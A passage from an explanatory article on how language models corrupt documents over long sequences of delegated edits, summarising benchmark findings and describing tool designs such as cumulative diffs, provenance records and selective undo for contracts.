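The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. Python was the exception, with 17 models scoring at least 98%, the researchers' threshold for being ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on prose, so they may do worse on contracts.

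The score depends on how the researchers weighted each part, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words disappeared. For the two Claude models, only about a quarter of the loss was missing content. The rest was content that was present but wrong, so checking the document's length would reveal little of the damage.

The losses look more like the second column of the first table than the steady 1%. Large failures accounted for at least 80% of every model's loss, and many runs had no such failures. The losses also didn't compound at a constant rate. If every round trip had done as much damage as the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have ended at 72% instead of 81%.

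Repetition probably explains some of that difference, because most document sets had fewer than ten pairs of instructions and the later rounds reused them. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 ended at 87% when it repeated one pair ten times and at 67% when the pairs varied. A developer should therefore test a tool on different edits. The sequences should also be long, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20.

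### Longer documents, longer sequences and extra files

Laban and colleagues tested how document size affected GPT-5.4's performance in five fields. After two interactions, the model scored 97% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90% on documents of 10,000. After 20 interactions, the scores fell to 91% and 60%. A forty-page contract would normally be longer than 10,000 tokens.

In a longer sequence of 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell from 73% after the first 20 to 59% at the end. The loss slowed but didn't stop, even though the tasks were repeats.

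In the main test, each model also received related files that it didn't need, such as a reimbursement policy alongside the ledger. Leaving these out raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. Across the four models tested, the gain after 20 interactions ranged from 3 to 8 points. An editing tool should therefore send the model only the files it needs for the request.

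### Why file and code tools didn't help

In the main test, models wrote out every file in full. Four GPT models repeated the test with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and running Python. Their final scores were about 6 points lower on average with the tools. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT-4.1 fell from 49.5% to 40.4%. The drop is surprising because a short program can change one line without altering the rest of the file.

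The models often didn't work that way. GPT-5.4 relied solely on writing files by hand in 49% of tasks, and GPT-4.1 did so in 75%. Writing a whole file through a tool still means regenerating it, an objection Willison made in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. The models also had to process two to five times as much input, which may have made them less accurate.

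The tools didn't include a search-and-replace command like the one in Claude Code, so the result doesn't show whether targeted edits would work. Search-and-replace is a clumsy way to split a ledger into files, because nearly every entry has to move. Having software copy entries by line number might work better, but the experiment didn't test it.

Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps. The benchmark doesn't measure task completion or user satisfaction, and its tool setup doesn't represent production systems. Microsoft adds that production systems can reduce the losses with verification and specialized tools, but gives no figures for this.

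A model that did nothing would score 100%, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps by whether the model had attempted the task. In 94% of them, it had attempted all or part of it. But 17% were only partial attempts, which are easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### Newer models and fuller setups

These scores are already old. The newest GPT model in the test dates from March 2026, and the series had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% over the previous 16 months. Current models probably preserve more of a document, but they could still have occasional large failures even if their average score is much higher.

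Evidence on better setups is indirect. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) compared ways of converting legislation to XML, a structured text format. Results varied most when a single agent kept all its work in one long context. A fuller system that stored its progress between steps and passed it between agents eliminated the very low scores. Conversion is a single job rather than a series of edits, but preventing rare bad results would also help most on DELEGATE-52.

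Agents that edit files in their native formats have trouble with long tasks too. In *DocOps* (2026), performance fell substantially when agents had to keep track of more steps and preserve more of the document's structure.

### Comparing each version with the original

An editing tool can limit accumulated damage with this procedure:

1. Save an untouched copy of the original before the first edit.
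2. Record every edit and who accepted it.
3. Show the latest diff after each edit, and let the user switch to a *cumulative diff*, which compares the current version with the original.
4. Rerun the protected-item checks against the original, allowing for changes that the user has approved.
5. Let the user undo any one edit without losing the later ones.

A cumulative diff can reveal a change that looks harmless at each step. Here are three edits to the supplier clause:

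| Edit | Request | Latest diff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Put this in plainer English" | "shall deliver" becomes "will deliver" |
| 9 | "Make the tone friendlier" | "will deliver" becomes "will aim to deliver" |
| 15 | "Shorten this clause" | "will aim to deliver" becomes "aims to deliver" |

A busy reviewer might accept three successive edits to a contract, but the cumulative diff shows that together they changed "shall deliver" to "aims to deliver", which may no longer oblige the supplier to deliver on time. *Crafter* (2026) reports a similar problem in scientific figures, which became less faithful over repeated repairs although no single round looked abnormal. Its system returns to the best version so far whenever a round makes the figure worse.

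Users still need the diff of the latest edit, because after dozens of edits the cumulative diff may be too long to read closely. If the tool has reorganized the document, nearly every line may appear as changed. In that case, software can compare the parsed content, as DELEGATE-52 does. After the tool splits a ledger, for example, the software can check that the new files contain the same entries and add up to the same total.

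Checks on protected items need to compare each edit with the original document. Suppose a check fails to run and an edit changes "30 days" to "90 days". Later checks that compare each edit only with the version before it will protect the 90, while a comparison with the original will expose the error at the next check. If the user has approved a change from 30 to 45, the checks should use 45 as the correct value from then on.

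Image editing provides some evidence for this rule. *ConserveEdit* (2026) found that checking each edit against the source image kept drift flat over a series of edits, while checking against the latest image let drift accumulate when no mask protected the rest of the picture.

A later edit can also undo an earlier one that the user wanted, and a comparison with the original won't flag text that has returned to its old wording. *EditAgent* (2026) handles this in images by having a model review the original, the earlier results and the current image after each turn to check whether every earlier request still holds. For a contract, software could rerun the tests for past requests, such as whether the supplier's new name still appears everywhere.

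### What to record about each edit

A *provenance record* is a stored account of which parts of a document came from the tool and who accepted them. An entry for the payment change could look like this:

```
{"edit": 5, "request": "Give the buyer 21 days to pay",
 "clause": 3, "old": "14 days", "new": "21 days",
 "written_by": "model", "accepted_by": "buyer's lawyer",
 "how_accepted": "individually", "depends_on": []}
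```

The software can then match each change in the cumulative diff to an accepted edit and show any unmatched changes first. The `how_accepted` field records whether someone approved an edit individually or in bulk.

OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), logs every file that it creates, changes or deletes. It also saves a snapshot in Git at each step that modifies files. If it can't write the log to disk, it keeps working. That suits a log meant for quick undo, but a tool for editing contracts should not save an edit it can't record, because nobody could later tell who had accepted it.

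### Undoing one edit without losing the others

The simplest way to undo an edit is to restore the version saved just before it, but this also erases all later edits. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this on changes to the software around AI agents, and restoring a full snapshot lost later valid work in all 300 cases.

*Selective undo* removes one edit and keeps the later ones. A three-way merge can do this by comparing the versions just before and just after the unwanted edit, then applying the reverse of that difference to the current version. Suppose edit 3 changed the delivery deadline from 30 days to 45, and edit 5 gave the buyer 21 days to pay. Undoing edit 3 restores the 30-day delivery deadline and keeps the 21-day payment period.

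Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file:

| Later change by someone else | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Edit undone | Edit undone | Edit undone |
| In another paragraph | Edit undone, later work lost | File left alone | Edit undone, later work kept |
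| On the same line | Edit undone, later work lost | File left alone | File left alone |

Each result was the same for all four test files. The files were small and the changes came one after another, so the experiment doesn't cover large files or two people editing at once. When the merge doesn't change the file, the tool should show the user both versions of the line and let them choose which to keep.

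In a table of records, the tool can restore a cell's old value only if the cell still contains the value the tool wrote. Waghmare and Sufi tried this in a small database. Restoring values this way preserved later changes to other rows, and did nothing when someone had since changed the same row.

### When later edits depend on the one being undone

*Baseline* (2025) defines the goal of selective undo as the document that would exist if the unwanted edit had never happened but all the later ones had. That document is easy to work out when a later edit overwrites the earlier one. If edit 3 changed the delivery deadline to 45 days and edit 8 changed it to 60, undoing edit 3 should leave the deadline at 60.

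Undoing an edit is much harder when a later edit builds on it. Suppose edit 3 adds the definition "'Late Delivery' means delivery after the agreed date", and edit 6 adds a fee for each Late Delivery in another clause. A three-way merge can remove the definition without a conflict, because no later edit changed that paragraph. The fee then depends on a term that the contract no longer defines. *LEDGER* (2026) includes similar sequences in its tests of document editing, such as adding a definition, then an example that uses it, then a reference to both.

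One solution is to undo the dependent edits too, which is called a *cascade*. *VideoBanana* (2026), a paper on video editing, includes cascades and lets a redo restore the first edit without its dependent edits. But in a contract, a cascade that happens without warning would delete the late fee clause when the user only wanted to remove a definition it uses. The tool should list the affected edits and let the user undo them all, keep the definition, or remove it and reword the fee clause.

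To make that list, the tool needs a record of which edits depend on which. It can fill in the `depends_on` field when it saves an edit, by checking the edit for defined terms, cross-references and function names that earlier edits introduced. It will miss some dependencies, such as a price that someone agreed to because of the longer delivery deadline, so it should put the undo through the same checks and review as any other edit. It should also keep the old entry and record the undo as a new one, so that the user can reverse the undo too.
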